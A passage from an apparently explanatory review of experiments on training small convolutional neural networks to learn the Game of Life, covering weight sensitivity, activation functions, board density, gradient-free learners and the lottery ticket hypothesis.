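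They tested neither idea, but noise is a plausible explanation. With 64 runs each, two settings that both have a true success rate of 30 percent will have observed rates that differ by ten percentage points or more about a fifth of the time. Sharing boards within a setting could add to the noise, because an unhelpful sequence of boards would affect all 64 networks.

### Retraining from altered weights

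Springer and Kenyon also studied how much success depends on the exact initial weights. They took one minimal one-step network that had learned the rule, slightly altered its initial weights and trained it again. They also tried altering its final weights and continuing training. For each kind of change, they trained 128 networks on half a million boards each, well over the number that successful minimal networks needed.

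| Weights altered | Alteration | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Reverse the sign of one weight | about 20% |
| Initial | Reverse the signs of four to six weights | rises above 50% |
| Initial | Add a random number between −0.25 and 0.25 to every weight | about 36% |
| Final | Reverse the sign of one weight | about 90% |

*Life Is Easier for Big Networks* describes the result in the top row as a failure of 20 percent of the models that had learned the game, but all the altered copies came from a single model. Another successful network might have been much more robust or much more fragile, and training more copies of this one could not settle that. The network has only 25 weights, so the 128 copies with one reversed sign provide at most 25 distinct tests, each repeated about five times. A failure rate of 20 percent probably means that about five of the 25 signs mattered.

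The experiment also lacks a baseline. Springer and Kenyon report no runs in which they retrained the network from its unaltered initial weights on new boards. Some of those runs might have failed too, because different boards lead to different updates. Without their failure rate, we cannot tell how much of the 20 percent is due to the reversed sign.

Springer and Kenyon conclude that minimal networks are sensitive to small changes in their initial weights, but their results also show considerable tolerance. When the sign of one initial weight in a successful start was reversed, the network still learned the rule in about 80 percent of runs, compared with 4.7 percent from a fresh random start. With roughly four to six signs reversed, it still succeeded about half the time, whereas choosing all 25 signs at random would reverse about twelve. The successful start therefore lay in a fairly large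 region of good starts, although such regions must be rare among all possible starts.

Small changes to all the initial weights also mattered, and apparently did more harm to this network than a large change to one. The initial weights have an average size of 0.8, so reversing the sign of one moves it by 1.6 on average. The random additions moved each weight by only 0.125 on average, and the total distance (the square root of the summed squares) was typically about 0.7, yet they caused more failures than a single reversed sign did.

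The 90 percent figure for the final weights is harder to interpret because trained weights are much larger than initial ones, so reversing the sign of one is a drastic change. Springer and Kenyon left out the results of adding random numbers to the final weights because such small numbers had little effect on weights of that size.

Reversing the sign of a weight can be a drastic change. In the hand-made network, a weight of −10 keeps cells with four or more live neighbours dead, and reversing it makes all of those cells come alive. To undo this, training would have to move the weight by 20, which takes about 20,000 updates of 0.001 each, even if every update goes in the right direction. Training on half a million boards allows 62,500 updates. The experiment therefore shows that training rarely repairs a badly damaged solution, not that correct solutions are fragile under small changes.

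Ahmed and Davis repeated these tests and included copies with no reversed signs. They had too few successful minimal ReLU networks, so they used networks of double width, which also failed more often as more signs were reversed. Success fell most in minimal networks with SiLU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU, although these networks had learned the rule in 15 of 16 runs from random starts. Sensitivity to reversed signs is therefore a poor explanation for the low success rate of minimal ReLU networks, because a network can be easy to train from scratch but hard to retrain after its signs are reversed.

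### What the fixed settings leave open

Springer and Kenyon's results show that, with the training method they used, a network that can represent the rule may still rarely learn it. Nye and Saxe (2018), in *Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?*, had found a similar gap for the parity function, which applies the odd-or-even test of Rule 150 to longer inputs. When they started training from the known efficient solution plus random noise, the network reached a low error only if the noise was small. Typical random starts did not lead to a low error.

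The title of Springer and Kenyon's paper makes a claim about neural networks in general. But all their networks used ReLU, one distribution of initial weights and one optimiser setting, and any of these could have caused some of the failures.

The initial weights are a particular problem because their effect depends on the network's size. A unit that adds up many inputs produces larger sums than a unit with few, so wider layers usually start with smaller weights. Hanin and Rolnick (2018), in *How to Start Training*, proved that the average squared signal in a ReLU network stays constant from layer to layer if the variance of the initial weights is 2 divided by the number of inputs per unit. With a larger variance, the signal grows exponentially with depth.

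Springer and Kenyon always use a variance of 1. The 1×1 units have 2m inputs, so the rule gives a variance of 1/m. A variance of 1 is therefore exactly right at minimal width and 24 times too large at the greatest width. The 3×3 units of later stages have 9m inputs, so the rule gives 2/(9m), and a variance of 1 is 4.5m times too large. Leaving biases aside, each additional stage therefore multiplies the average squared signal by m × 4.5m = 4.5m², which is 2,592 at 24 times the minimal width. Four additional stages make the typical signal in a five-step network almost seven million times as large as in a one-step network of the same width.

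Width and initial scale thus changed together in these experiments. The wide one-step networks succeeded even though their initial scale became less suitable as width increased, so better scaling might have lowered the width they needed. For three to five steps, the poor results at up to 24 times the minimal width may be due as much to the enormous initial signals as to the difficulty of the task. Distinguishing these causes would require runs with properly scaled weights.

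Minimal networks have a different handicap, which would also affect them on other tasks. Lu, Karniadakis and Su (2018), in *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets*, trained ReLU networks with ten layers of two units to compute the absolute value of a number. Two units in a single layer are enough for this, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). But about 90 percent of the networks ended up giving the same output for every input, regardless of the optimizer or common initialization used. If all units in a layer output 0 for every input, the layer passes no information about the input to later layers, and training can no longer correct the weights before it.

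Lu and colleagues also derived the probability that a randomly initialized network has such a silent layer for a given input. If the biases start at 0, their formula for L(1,m) becomes

1 − (1 − 2⁻²ᵐ)(1 − 2⁻ᵐ).

The probability that a network is silent on a given patch with at least one live cell is 62.5 percent at minimal width and 14 percent at triple width. A network that is silent on one patch may still respond to others, and training can then change its weights. But the lower probability at triple width suggests that widening a network helps because a layer with more units is less likely to have all of them silent.

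This kind of collapse explains only some of the failures. Springer and Kenyon mention networks, in the runs at eight times the minimal width, that ended up predicting that all cells would be dead, with a loss well over 1. A network that makes the same prediction for every cell minimizes its loss by outputting the average share of live cells. In the one-step task this share is about 14 percent, which gives a loss of 0.41, and in any task with two possible states the best constant prediction has a loss of at most 0.69. These networks must therefore have given live cells a probability of being alive that was very close to 0, far below the average share. Very large sums in the final unit would produce such extreme outputs, so the oversized initial weights may be at fault here too, but Springer and Kenyon do not identify the cause.

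Some failures may also have been runs that stopped too early. Successful networks needed many more boards to learn to predict more steps ahead, but every network was limited to one million. A network that would have needed two million counts as a failure, just like one that would never have learned the rule.

Changing several of these choices at once makes the success rate much higher. Bibin and Dereventsov trained minimal ReLU networks on boards with a density of 0.38, used squared error as the loss and left out the final sigmoid unit. With Adam, 24 of 100 runs learned one step of the game. Of the seven learning rates they tried, 0.001 worked best in this setting. Springer and Kenyon used the same rate, so it does not explain the higher success rate.

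## Changing the activation function, the training boards or the learning method

Springer and Kenyon's minimal networks learned one step of the game in 4.7 percent of runs. Later experiments with networks of about the same size reached 24, 89 and 100 percent. Each changed something that Springer and Kenyon had held fixed, and most changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change raised the success rate.

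### The density of the training boards

Springer and Kenyon also trained minimal one-step networks on boards of a fixed density instead of random densities. The success rate peaked at a density of about 0.35 to 0.38, and at 0.35 it was 14 percent. If they trained 64 networks per density, as in the main experiment, that is nine successes, compared with three in the main experiment. Two settings with the same true success rate would differ this much about one time in eight, so the peak is suggestive but could be due to chance.

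The reason proposed for it concerns the boards that the game produces. According to Ahmed and Davis, 0.38 is the density at which a cell is most likely to be alive after one step. Suppose each cell is alive with probability d, independently of the others. Adding the probability of three live neighbours to that of a live cell with two gives the probability that a cell is alive at the next step:

56d³(1 − d)⁵ + d · 28d²(1 − d)⁶ = 28d³(1 − d)⁵(3 − d).

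The derivative is zero where 9d² − 28d + 9 = 0, which gives d ≈ 0.364. At that density, 37 percent of cells are alive after one step.

The gap between 0.364 and 0.38 comes from the edge of the board. The formula is for cells with eight neighbours, but Springer and Kenyon count the cells beyond the edge as dead. A cell on the side of the board therefore has only five neighbours that can be alive, and a corner cell has three. The probability of being alive at the next step is 10d³(1 − d)²(2 − d) for a side cell and d³(4 − 3d) for a corner cell, and both are still rising at d = 0.364. A 32×32 board has 900 inner cells, 120 on the sides and four in the corners. The average probability over all of them is highest at d = 0.379.

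More live cells among the correct answers could plausibly help. With random densities, a network that always predicts "dead" is right on 86 percent of cells, so it has a fairly low loss without having learned anything. At a density of 0.38 it is right on only 63 percent. But density changes other properties of the boards too:

| Density | Cells alive after one step | Cells with two, three or four live neighbours |
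|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 21% | 49% |
| 0.3 | 34% | 69% |
| 0.38 | 37% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 15% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.04% | 0.5% |
| Random, from 0 to 1 | 14% | 33% |

A nearly correct network makes its mistakes on cells with two, three or four live neighbours, which are on either side of the rule's thresholds. On boards without edges, the share of these cells is largest at a density of 0.369, almost the same density at which the answers are most balanced between live and dead. Varying the density therefore cannot show whether the balance of the answers or the share of these cells matters. Giving live cells more weight in the loss would be a better test, because it changes the balance without changing the neighbourhoods.

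The peak may also be specific to small ReLU networks. Ahmed and Davis trained 16 networks at each of several densities from 0.05 to 0.95. Their double-width ReLU networks did best at 0.40 and 0.60, with five successes at each, although far fewer cells are alive after one step from 0.60. They consider their runs too few to confirm or refute the earlier peak. Networks with the smooth activation function SiLU did best at about 0.5. Networks with learned polynomials as activation functions succeeded in every run at most of the densities, but five of the 16 double-width networks failed at 0.35, close to the supposed optimum.

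No network of any kind succeeded at a density of 0.95. At that density, a cell has about a 1 in 65,000 chance of being alive after one step, so at most one in eight batches, each of eight boards, has a live cell in its target outputs.

### One designed board against random boards

Bibin and Dereventsov chose a density of 0.38 for their random boards because of the reported peak and because a step of the game changes the average density very little at that value. By the formula above, a board without edges keeps its density at d ≈ 0.370. A stable density matters mostly for longer predictions, where each stage's output is the next stage's input.

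They tested whether a network would learn the rule better from a carefully constructed board than from random ones. They filled a 32×32 square with patterns they considered important, then reflected it horizontally and vertically to make a single 64×64 board. Each patch then appears in up to four orientations, which should encourage the network to give the eight neighbours equal weights. The reflections can only partly achieve this, because they swap left with right and top with bottom but never a corner with a side, and so do not encourage the network to weight diagonal and adjacent neighbours equally.

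The networks had minimal width and used either ReLU or tanh in the 3×3 layer. Bibin and Dereventsov trained them with ten optimisers, tried seven learning rates for each combination and kept the best. They then ran 100 networks for 10,000 epochs on either the designed board or a new random board each time. A run counted as a success if the network made no mistake on 100 random boards of 100×100 cells. For one step, this test is nearly exhaustive. If the test boards also had a density of 0.38, even the rarest of the 512 patches would occur about 165 times. The success rates may be slightly too high because the learning-rate search used the same training data as the final runs.

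These are the results with the optimiser Adam:

| Task | Activation | Random boards | Designed board |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | tanh | 89% | 96% |
| One step | ReLU | 24% | 25% |
| Two steps, one network applied twice | tanh | 44% | 81% |
| Two steps, one network applied twice | ReLU | 8% | 25% |
| Two steps, two networks in sequence | tanh | 15% | 68% |
| Two steps, two networks in sequence | ReLU | 2% | 2% |

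For one step, the activation function made a much larger difference than the optimiser or the board. With random boards, success rates across the ten optimisers ranged from 47 to 92 percent with tanh and from 3 to 24 percent with ReLU. The best ReLU result on the designed board was 29 percent.

The designed board helped most when the network had to learn two steps of the automaton. When one tanh network was applied twice, four of the ten optimisers never succeeded with random boards, but all ten succeeded at least sometimes with the designed board. Bibin and Dereventsov attribute the advantage to the choice of patterns, since random boards contain many redundant ones.

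Their comparison does not isolate the effect of the board's design, though, because the designed board was the same at every update while the random boards changed each time, which makes the weight updates noisier. Training on a single random board would have shown how much of the benefit comes from repetition alone. The results for plain gradient descent with momentum, which does not adapt its step sizes to individual weights, suggest that repetition might matter. Its success rate on one step with tanh rose from 60 to 95 percent, a much larger gain than Adam's.

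Applying one network twice also worked better than training two in sequence. The two-network version has 46 weights instead of 23 and has to learn the same rule twice. Reusing one network builds in the fact that the rule is the same at every step. More weights therefore made this task harder, the opposite of what Springer and Kenyon found when they widened their networks.

No network in Bibin and Dereventsov's experiments learned to predict three or more steps, whatever the optimiser, learning rate, activation function or board. Bibin and Dereventsov think this is probably because the game is unpredictable, but the starting board fully determines the board three steps later, and some of Springer and Kenyon's wider networks learned to predict it. The limit of 10,000 epochs may have contributed, since with random boards several optimisers needed more than 9,500 epochs on average for their successful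 two-step runs.

### Ten activation functions at minimal width

Ahmed and Davis kept closer to Springer and Kenyon's set-up, using the same architecture, batch size and optimiser settings but changing the activation function after the 3×3 and 1×1 units. Their training boards had a density of 0.5. They tested ten functions in 16 runs each and later trained 128 networks for each version of the two functions with adjustable shapes.

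| Activation function | Output for a sum z | Trainable numbers | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned polynomial | w₀ + w₁z + w₂z² | 34 | 128 of 128 |
| Parametric ReLU | z if positive, otherwise az with a learned | 28 | 124 of 128 |
| Square | z² | 25 | 15 of 16 |
| SiLU | z · sigmoid(z) | 25 | 15 of 16 |
| Absolute value | √(z²) | 25 | 8 of 16 |
| Leaky ReLU | z if positive, otherwise a small fixed fraction of z | 25 | 4 of 16 |
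| CELU | z if positive, otherwise eᶻ − 1 | 25 | 1 of 16 |
| ReLU | z if positive, otherwise 0 | 25 | 0 of 16 |
| tanh | S-curve from −1 to 1 | 25 | 0 of 16 |
| Sigmoid | S-curve from 0 to 1 | 25 | 0 of 16 |

Ahmed and Davis judged success on their 304 boards, not on all 512 patches, so a few networks counted as successes could still get some patches wrong. The success rates are also uncertain because they come from small numbers of runs. After 15 successes in 16 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 70 to nearly 100 percent, and after none in 16 it could be as high as 21 percent. Still, the highest and lowest rates in the table are much too far apart to be explained by chance.

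Ahmed and Davis suspected that ReLU, which never decreases as its input grows, was a poor match for a rule whose output has to rise and fall. Their results largely support this. The square, SiLU and the absolute value all decrease over part of their range, and in the 16-run test they did better than every function that never decreases. The square's success is the least surprising, since a single squared unit can distinguish the cases. Ahmed and Davis also consider smoothness helpful, but tanh and the sigmoid are smooth and never succeeded, so smoothness is not enough by itself.

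Another experiment, in which Ahmed and Davis froze parts of the network, complicates this account. The minimal network has three units before the final one, so learned polynomials add nine parameters to the usual 25, and parametric ReLU adds three.

| What was trainable | Learned polynomial | Parametric ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% (34 numbers) | 97% (28 numbers) |
| All except the weights of the 1×1 units | 100% (29 numbers) | 100% (23 numbers) |
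| All except the activation functions | 78% (25 numbers) | 59% (25 numbers) |

Parametric ReLU with its slope for negative sums frozen at 0.25 never decreases, but it still succeeded in 59 percent of runs, more than the absolute value. An activation function therefore does not have to decrease anywhere for training to succeed. Unlike ReLU, this function never has a zero gradient, so training can still correct a unit whose sum is negative on every patch. The ordinary leaky ReLU, which succeeded in four of 16 runs, has the same advantage to a lesser degree because its slope for negative sums is only 0.01 by default in PyTorch, the software that Ahmed and Davis used.

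The frozen polynomials are easier to explain. Before training, they rise steadily over the range of sums that normally occur. But a polynomial with a squared term has a turning point. Freezing the coefficients doesn't remove it, and a unit can reach it by changing its bias.

The most surprising result is in the middle row, where the networks learned the rule every time by adjusting the 3×3 weights and the activation functions, while the 1×1 units, including the final one, kept their random initial weights. With parametric ReLU, these networks had only 23 trainable numbers, two fewer than the ReLU networks that never succeeded. Four networks failed when everything was trainable and none failed when the 1×1 weights were frozen, but that difference could be due to chance.

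The idea of learning activation functions comes from Kolmogorov-Arnold networks. In the 1950s, Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold showed that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region can be written using only sums and functions of one variable. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks learn these one-variable functions, whereas ordinary networks learn weights and keep their activation functions fixed. For nine variables, the theorem's formula has 19 outer functions, each applied to a sum of nine terms. The Game of Life needs only one outer function, because a single weighted sum of the nine cells determines the next state.

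Michalski, Ferenc and Górka (2025), in *Convolutional Kolmogorov Arnold Networks as an accurate alternative to Convolutional Neural Networks*, had already trained a convolutional Kolmogorov-Arnold network on the game. They compared the learned kernels, the sets of weights applied to each patch, with the ones they expected, and report that both their network and an ordinary convolutional network recovered the rule. Ahmed and Davis report that the smallest of these models to succeed in all ten runs had 140 parameters. That is more than five times as many as the minimal ReLU network has, so this result is weak evidence about learning at minimal width. The polynomial version needs about a quarter of those 140 parameters.

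### Why tanh succeeded in one study and failed in the other

With Adam, random boards and minimal width, tanh learned one step in 89 percent of Bibin and Dereventsov's runs and in none of Ahmed and Davis's 16. If the true rate had been 89 percent in both studies, 16 failures in a row would have a probability of less than one in a quadrillion. The cause must lie in the set-ups, which differ in many ways:

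| | Bibin and Dereventsov | Ahmed and Davis |
|---|---|---|
| After the 3×3 units | one unit with ReLU | one unit with tanh, then one with a sigmoid |
| Loss | squared error | not stated |
| Learning rate | 0.03, the best of seven | 0.001 |
| Density | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| Boards per update | one of 64×64 | eight of 32×32 |
| Length of a run | 10,000 epochs | not stated |
| Test | 100 boards of 100×100 | 304 boards of 32×32, twice in a row |

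The low learning rate may be part of the explanation, but not all of it. It is thirty times smaller than the one that worked best for tanh with Adam. However, Bibin and Dereventsov also trained tanh networks with Nadam, a close relative of Adam, and 77 percent of runs with a learning rate of 0.001 succeeded.

The test is unlikely to be responsible either, because both studies require perfect accuracy and a network that had learned the rule would pass both tests. The network in Ahmed and Davis's version can represent the rule. The hand-set tanh weights from the other study keep the two kinds of cells well apart, and a further tanh unit and a sigmoid unit can preserve that separation.

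That leaves the density, the loss, the length of training and the last layers. The last layers are a plausible cause because tanh is nearly flat for large positive and negative sums. A correction to the 3×3 weights passes through the second tanh unit and shrinks almost to nothing if that unit is on a flat part of its curve. In Bibin and Dereventsov's network, the output unit uses ReLU, which passes corrections on at full size whenever its sum is positive. Ahmed and Davis observed that training of sigmoid networks, which have the same flat parts, tended to level off, but they did not report the same analysis for tanh.

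The results for ReLU also differ, though less. At Bibin and Dereventsov's rate of 24 percent, 16 failures in a row would happen about once in 80 attempts. Something in Bibin and Dereventsov's set-up seems to favour both ReLU and tanh, and density and loss are the most likely causes. The simplest way to find out would be to start from one set-up and swap in the other's settings one at a time. Until someone does this, Ahmed and Davis's ranking applies to their training conditions, and the zero for tanh is not evidence that tanh is unsuitable for the Game of Life.

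### Learners that do not use gradients

Gradient training can get stuck where no small change to the weights helps. Elser (2020), in *Reconstructing cellular automata rules from observations at nonconsecutive times*, treats the problem more like a sudoku. Given a single starting state and the state several steps later, the learner must find a rule and all the states in between that together satisfy every constraint.

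Elser gives every cell at every step its own copy of the rule table and its own copies of the cells in its neighbourhood. This splits the problem into two sets of constraints, each of which is easy to satisfy separately:

- A: at each cell, the copied neighbourhood, the copied rule and the cell's next state agree with one another.
- B: all copies of the same cell are equal, and all copies of the rule table are equal.

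During the search, the variables can take any real value. Let P_A(x) be the point nearest to x that satisfies A, and P_B(x) the nearest that satisfies B. The algorithm repeats the step

x → x + β(P_B(2P_A(x) − x) − P_A(x)),

where β sets the step size. The point 2P_A(x) − x lies on the far side of P_A(x), at the same distance as x. If the nearest point to it in B is P_A(x) itself, the bracket is zero and the search stops, and P_A(x) satisfies both sets. Elsewhere the search keeps moving, so it doesn't settle in a place that merely looks better than its surroundings.

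Elser tested this on two elementary automata, Rule 110 and the chaotic Rule 30, with 30 cells in a ring. For gaps of two to eight steps, the method found the correct rule in all 100 runs for each rule and gap. Between gaps of two and eight steps, the number of iterations rose from about 900 to two million for Rule 30, and from 2,000 to 5.1 million for Rule 110.

An elementary rule is a weak test, since a computer can try all 256. Elser therefore also chose a random rule with a neighbourhood of six cells. Such a rule has 64 table entries, so there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible rules, too many to try. Given two states three steps apart on a ring of 200 cells, the method found the correct rule in all 20 runs, with an average of 28 million iterations, or more than eight hours of computing. When the states were two steps apart, it found three different rules that all fitted the data. The starting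 state contained only 63 of the 64 possible neighbourhoods, so the two states did not determine the rule.

Elser considered the full Game of Life, with its 512 table entries, probably beyond the method's reach and gave the learner a simpler problem. A cell is alive at the next step if the live cells in one part of its 3×3 patch number at least three and those in another part number at most three. The learner had to find the two parts, which means deciding for each of the nine positions whether it belongs to them. It succeeded in all 20 runs for every gap from two to five steps:

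| Steps between the boards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average iterations | 129 | 557 | 1,980 | 27,100 |

Elser reports that an iteration takes about as much computing as a gradient step, and one pair of boards as small as 16×16 was enough. Springer and Kenyon's minimal networks were trained on a million boards and never learned even two steps.

The two learners had different tasks, however. Elser's had to find only 18 yes-or-no values, because it was given both thresholds and the general form of the rule. That leaves 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible answers, few enough for a computer to try them all. Elser's learner also had to use the same rule at every step, which Springer and Kenyon did not require of their networks. Alien Life, a rule that Elser invented, is a harder test of the method. It has the same form but uses 5×5 patches, so there are 2⁵⁰ possible answers, about a quadrillion.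 The method recovered the rule in all ten runs with a gap of two steps and in all ten with a gap of three.

These results show that boards several steps apart contain enough information to identify the rule if the learner knows its general form. The unpredictability of the game therefore does not explain why minimal networks fail at three steps. But the constraint method is sensitive to its settings. For the six-cell rule, changing one setting by 0.15 reduced the success rate from 100 to about 20 percent. For Rule 30 at five steps, all runs succeeded with β = 0.2 but only one in a hundred did with β = 1, given the same total search time. The method also searches a large space, although an elementary rule consists of only eight bits. For Rule 30 across five steps, it adjusts nearly 1,800 numbers, most of them copies.

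*Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (Elser and Lal, 2026) applies the same algorithm to something closer to an ordinary neural network. Every unit outputs 1 or −1, depending on the sign of its weighted sum, which must stay at least a set distance from zero. When that distance is large enough, each unit effectively copies one input or combines two or three, as a logic gate does. These units have no useful gradient, but the constraint method can train them without one.

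Elser and Lal trained a network on single steps of Rule 30 in a ring of 16 cells. Its layers were fully connected, so it had no information about which cells were close together or that all cells follow the same rule. It had to learn separately for each output which three of the 16 inputs mattered. About 96 of the 65,536 possible states were enough to train it. Elser and Lal traced the large weights back from one output and found that it depended on exactly the right three cells and combined them as in the standard formula for Rule 30. Another output used a different but equivalent combination of gates.

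Gradient descent did almost as well here, which surprised the researchers. An ordinary ReLU network with the same layers, trained with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero, also reached perfect accuracy on new states from 96 or 128 training examples. It first learned to reproduce those examples. Much later, as the penalty continued to remove weights, it learned the rule rather suddenly. For two steps of Rule 30, where each output depends on five cells, the gradient-trained network had difficulty fitting even its training examples.

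Neither of these networks was small. Elser and Lal's version of the one-step network has 2,128 weights, although a convolutional network needs only a few units for an elementary rule. They expect that shared weights, as in a convolution, would be easy to add to their method, but their software does not yet include them. Bibin and Dereventsov come closest to a gradient-free test on minimal convolutional networks. They remark that they also tried genetic algorithms and a family of black-box optimisers, and that these behaved similarly to the gradient methods, but they published no success rates.

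## Whether the lottery ticket hypothesis explains the failures

Springer and Kenyon explain the benefit of width with the lottery ticket hypothesis, which comes from research on pruning, the removal of weights from a trained network. Engineers can often prune 90 percent of a network's weights without making it less accurate, so a much smaller network could represent the same function. Yet small networks usually do worse than large ones when trained from scratch.

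### The hypothesis and the experiments behind it

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that a large network trains successfully if one of its subnetworks happens to start with weights from which it could have learned the task alone. They call such a subnetwork a winning ticket. A large network contains many subnetworks, so it is more likely to contain a winning ticket, just as buying more lottery tickets raises the chance of winning.

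They looked for winning tickets with this procedure:

1. Give a network random weights and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the weights or units that matter least, usually those with the smallest trained weights.
4. Reset the remaining weights to their values from step 1.
5. Train the remaining subnetwork alone.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 and removing a few weights each time produced smaller winning tickets than doing all the pruning at once. As a control, Frankle and Carbin trained the same subnetworks from new random weights.

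Frankle and Carbin's simplest task was XOR, the odd-or-even rule for two inputs. Two ReLU units are enough to represent it, but only 17.6 percent of 1,000 networks with two units reached a loss of zero. With ten units, 92.9 percent did. They then pruned successful ten-unit networks to two units, reset the remaining weights to their initial values and trained again. About 85 percent of these pruned networks reached zero loss, so the initial weights that survived pruning were far better starting points than a typical random draw.

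Frankle and Carbin also trained a network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units to recognise handwritten digits. After they removed 75 percent of its weights in one step, the remaining subnetwork learned 38 percent faster than the full network and was equally accurate. With gradual pruning, subnetworks with as few as 2 percent of the weights still learned as fast as the full network. Subnetworks that started from new random weights learned more slowly and were less accurate. In VGG-19, an image-recognition network with 20 million weights, they found winning tickets with 1.5 percent of the weights, but at the usual learning rate they could do so only by raising the rate gradually from zero at the start of training.

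These experiments show that some trained networks contain a subnetwork that can learn the task alone, but not that the large network succeeded because of that subnetwork. The first version of the paper made this causal claim part of the hypothesis. In the final version, Frankle and Carbin only conjecture that gradient descent finds and trains a well-initialised subnetwork, and that wide networks are easier to train because they contain more candidates. They say that they did not demonstrate this. A lottery ticket explanation of why wider networks do better on the Game of Life depends on this conjecture.

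### How later work changed the hypothesis

The original procedure often fails on larger networks. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues pruned ResNet-50, a large image-recognition network, and reset it to its initial weights. The subnetwork reached 73.7 percent accuracy, barely more than the 73.4 percent it reached from new random weights. Resetting worked much better with weights from slightly later in training, 5.5 percent of the way through for ResNet-50 and 0.8 percent for the smaller ResNet-20.

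Frankle and colleagues connect this with the random order of the training data. They trained two copies of a network from the same weights on differently ordered data, then tested networks whose weights lay on the straight line between the two results. If the error did not rise along the line, they considered the starting point stable. At high levels of pruning, subnetworks matched the full network only from stable starting points. Since the weights at these points had already been partly trained, the researchers no longer called the subnetworks winning tickets. In his thesis, *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle likewise describes subnetworks that can learn alone "from an early point in training".

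This limitation does not rule out lottery tickets in the tiny networks trained on the Game of Life. But it is another reason to retrain a network on new boards from initial weights that previously led to success, a baseline missing from Springer and Kenyon's experiment.

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) tested which property of the initial weights matters by giving the weights of pruned subnetworks new values before retraining. The subnetworks learned poorly if the signs were random but well if every weight kept its original sign, even when all the weights in a layer had the same magnitude. A fairly large region of possible weights can therefore count as a lucky start. The minimal network for the Game of Life has 2²⁵ possible sign patterns, about 34 million, so three successes in 64 runs would be almost impossible if only a handful of patterns worked.

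The useful signs may come from training, however. *Sign-In to the Lottery* (Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) studied versions of ResNet-50 with 90 percent of the weights removed. With one pruning method, the original procedure reached 74.7 percent accuracy. A subnetwork that started with the learned signs but random sizes reached 74.9 percent, while one with the learned sizes but random signs reached only 70.9 percent. About half of the signs had changed since the start of training, as many as would differ between two random patterns, so the signs that made the subnetwork trainable came mostly from training the large network.

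*Find A Winning Sign* (Oh, Baik and Lee, 2025) presents a method for learning weight signs and a pruning pattern that can be transferred to any random initialization. The resulting subnetworks came close to the full network's accuracy, so they did not need lucky initial weights of their own. In *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, Maene, Li and Moens (2021) had already found that winning tickets tend to return to the region of weights that the large network reached. They concluded that the pruning procedure could not have found the tickets without first training the large network. On this view, a winning ticket may result from successful training rather than cause it.

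A stronger version of the hypothesis says that the subnetwork needs no training. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) summarises proofs that a sufficiently large random network contains subnetworks that approximate any given target network. If every run starts with a network that large, every run has a good subnetwork, so its presence cannot explain why one run succeeds and another fails. The proofs do not settle whether a triple-width network for the Game of Life is large enough.

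*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) offers the closest comparison with a cellular automaton. Its small networks learned known Boolean formulas, which output 1 if at least one of several groups of four inputs is all 1s. In one example, the full network was 97.8 percent accurate. The researchers kept a quarter of the weights in its main layer and reset them to their initial values, which gave an accuracy of 85.6 percent before retraining and 96.3 percent afterwards.

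Bebchuk and Shavit also examined which units detected which group of inputs. After retraining, the unit that detected a group was often different from the one in the full network. The initial weights therefore offered good starting points for several solutions, and training determined which one the network reached. Bebchuk and Shavit limit their conclusions to small networks that compute Boolean formulas, but a rule table for cells with two states is also a Boolean function.

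### Springer and Kenyon's argument

Springer and Kenyon reason roughly as follows:

1. Gradient training does not search the whole space of weights. It quickly settles in a local minimum near its start, and many local minima are poor.
2. Training therefore succeeds only if some group of weights starts in a favourable configuration.
3. A minimal network has no weights to spare, so the entire network has to start favourably. A wider network contains many groups, and one favourable group is enough.
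4. Minimal networks should therefore learn rarely and wider ones more often, and a small network with a favourable start should be sensitive to changes in its weights.

Their experiments agree with the predictions in step 4, and they describe their observations as consistent with the lottery ticket hypothesis. But they did not test the hypothesis, because they never pruned a successful wide network or retrained any of its subnetworks from their initial weights.

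The argument depends mostly on step 3, which assumes that extra units help because each group of them is another chance of good initial weights. Extra units could also help by changing how the other units learn. Success rates at different widths cannot distinguish these possibilities, because almost any explanation of the failures predicts that wider networks will do better.

The prediction about sensitivity does not settle the question either. Zhou and colleagues found that tickets tolerate large changes that preserve their signs. The SiLU results also show that networks can be sensitive to reversed signs and still have plenty of good starts. Springer and Kenyon added small random numbers to the initial weights, which does not separate the effect of signs from that of sizes. Additions between −0.25 and 0.25 would reverse about one of 25 signs on average, and only for weights close to zero.

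### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how much extra chances could contribute. It is only an illustration, because it relies on assumptions that are partly false. Suppose that a minimal network has a probability of 0.047 of starting favourably, the measured success rate, and that a wider network succeeds whenever it contains at least one favourable minimal network. With k independent chances, its success rate is then

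1 − (1 − 0.047)ᵏ.

A triple-width network has six 3×3 units and three 1×1 units. Dividing them into three separate minimal networks gives k = 3 and a success rate of 13 percent. But any two 3×3 units and any one 1×1 unit form a minimal network, which makes 15 × 3 = 45 combinations. If these were independent, the success rate would be 88 percent.

The 45 subnetworks are not independent, because each unit belongs to 15 of them, and two subnetworks that differ only in their 1×1 unit share all 20 weights of their 3×3 units. However, it is safe to assume that each subnetwork starts exactly as a minimal network would, because the initial weights had the same distribution at every width.

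Triple-width networks succeeded 60 percent of the time, which is between the two results and is the rate that about 19 independent chances would give. Three separate chances are clearly too few to explain it. Even if the true success rate for minimal networks were 13 percent, the top of its confidence interval, three chances would give only 34 percent, and the confidence interval for triple-width networks starts at 47 percent. Either overlapping subnetworks matter, or the extra units help in another way.

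Agreement with a range as wide as 13 to 88 percent is weak evidence for the lottery account. If only the weights of the 3×3 units mattered, for example, there would be 15 combinations and the predicted rate would be 51 percent. The calculation also assumes that the other units never disturb a favourable subnetwork and that the wide network has no solutions that use more units, and either assumption could be false.

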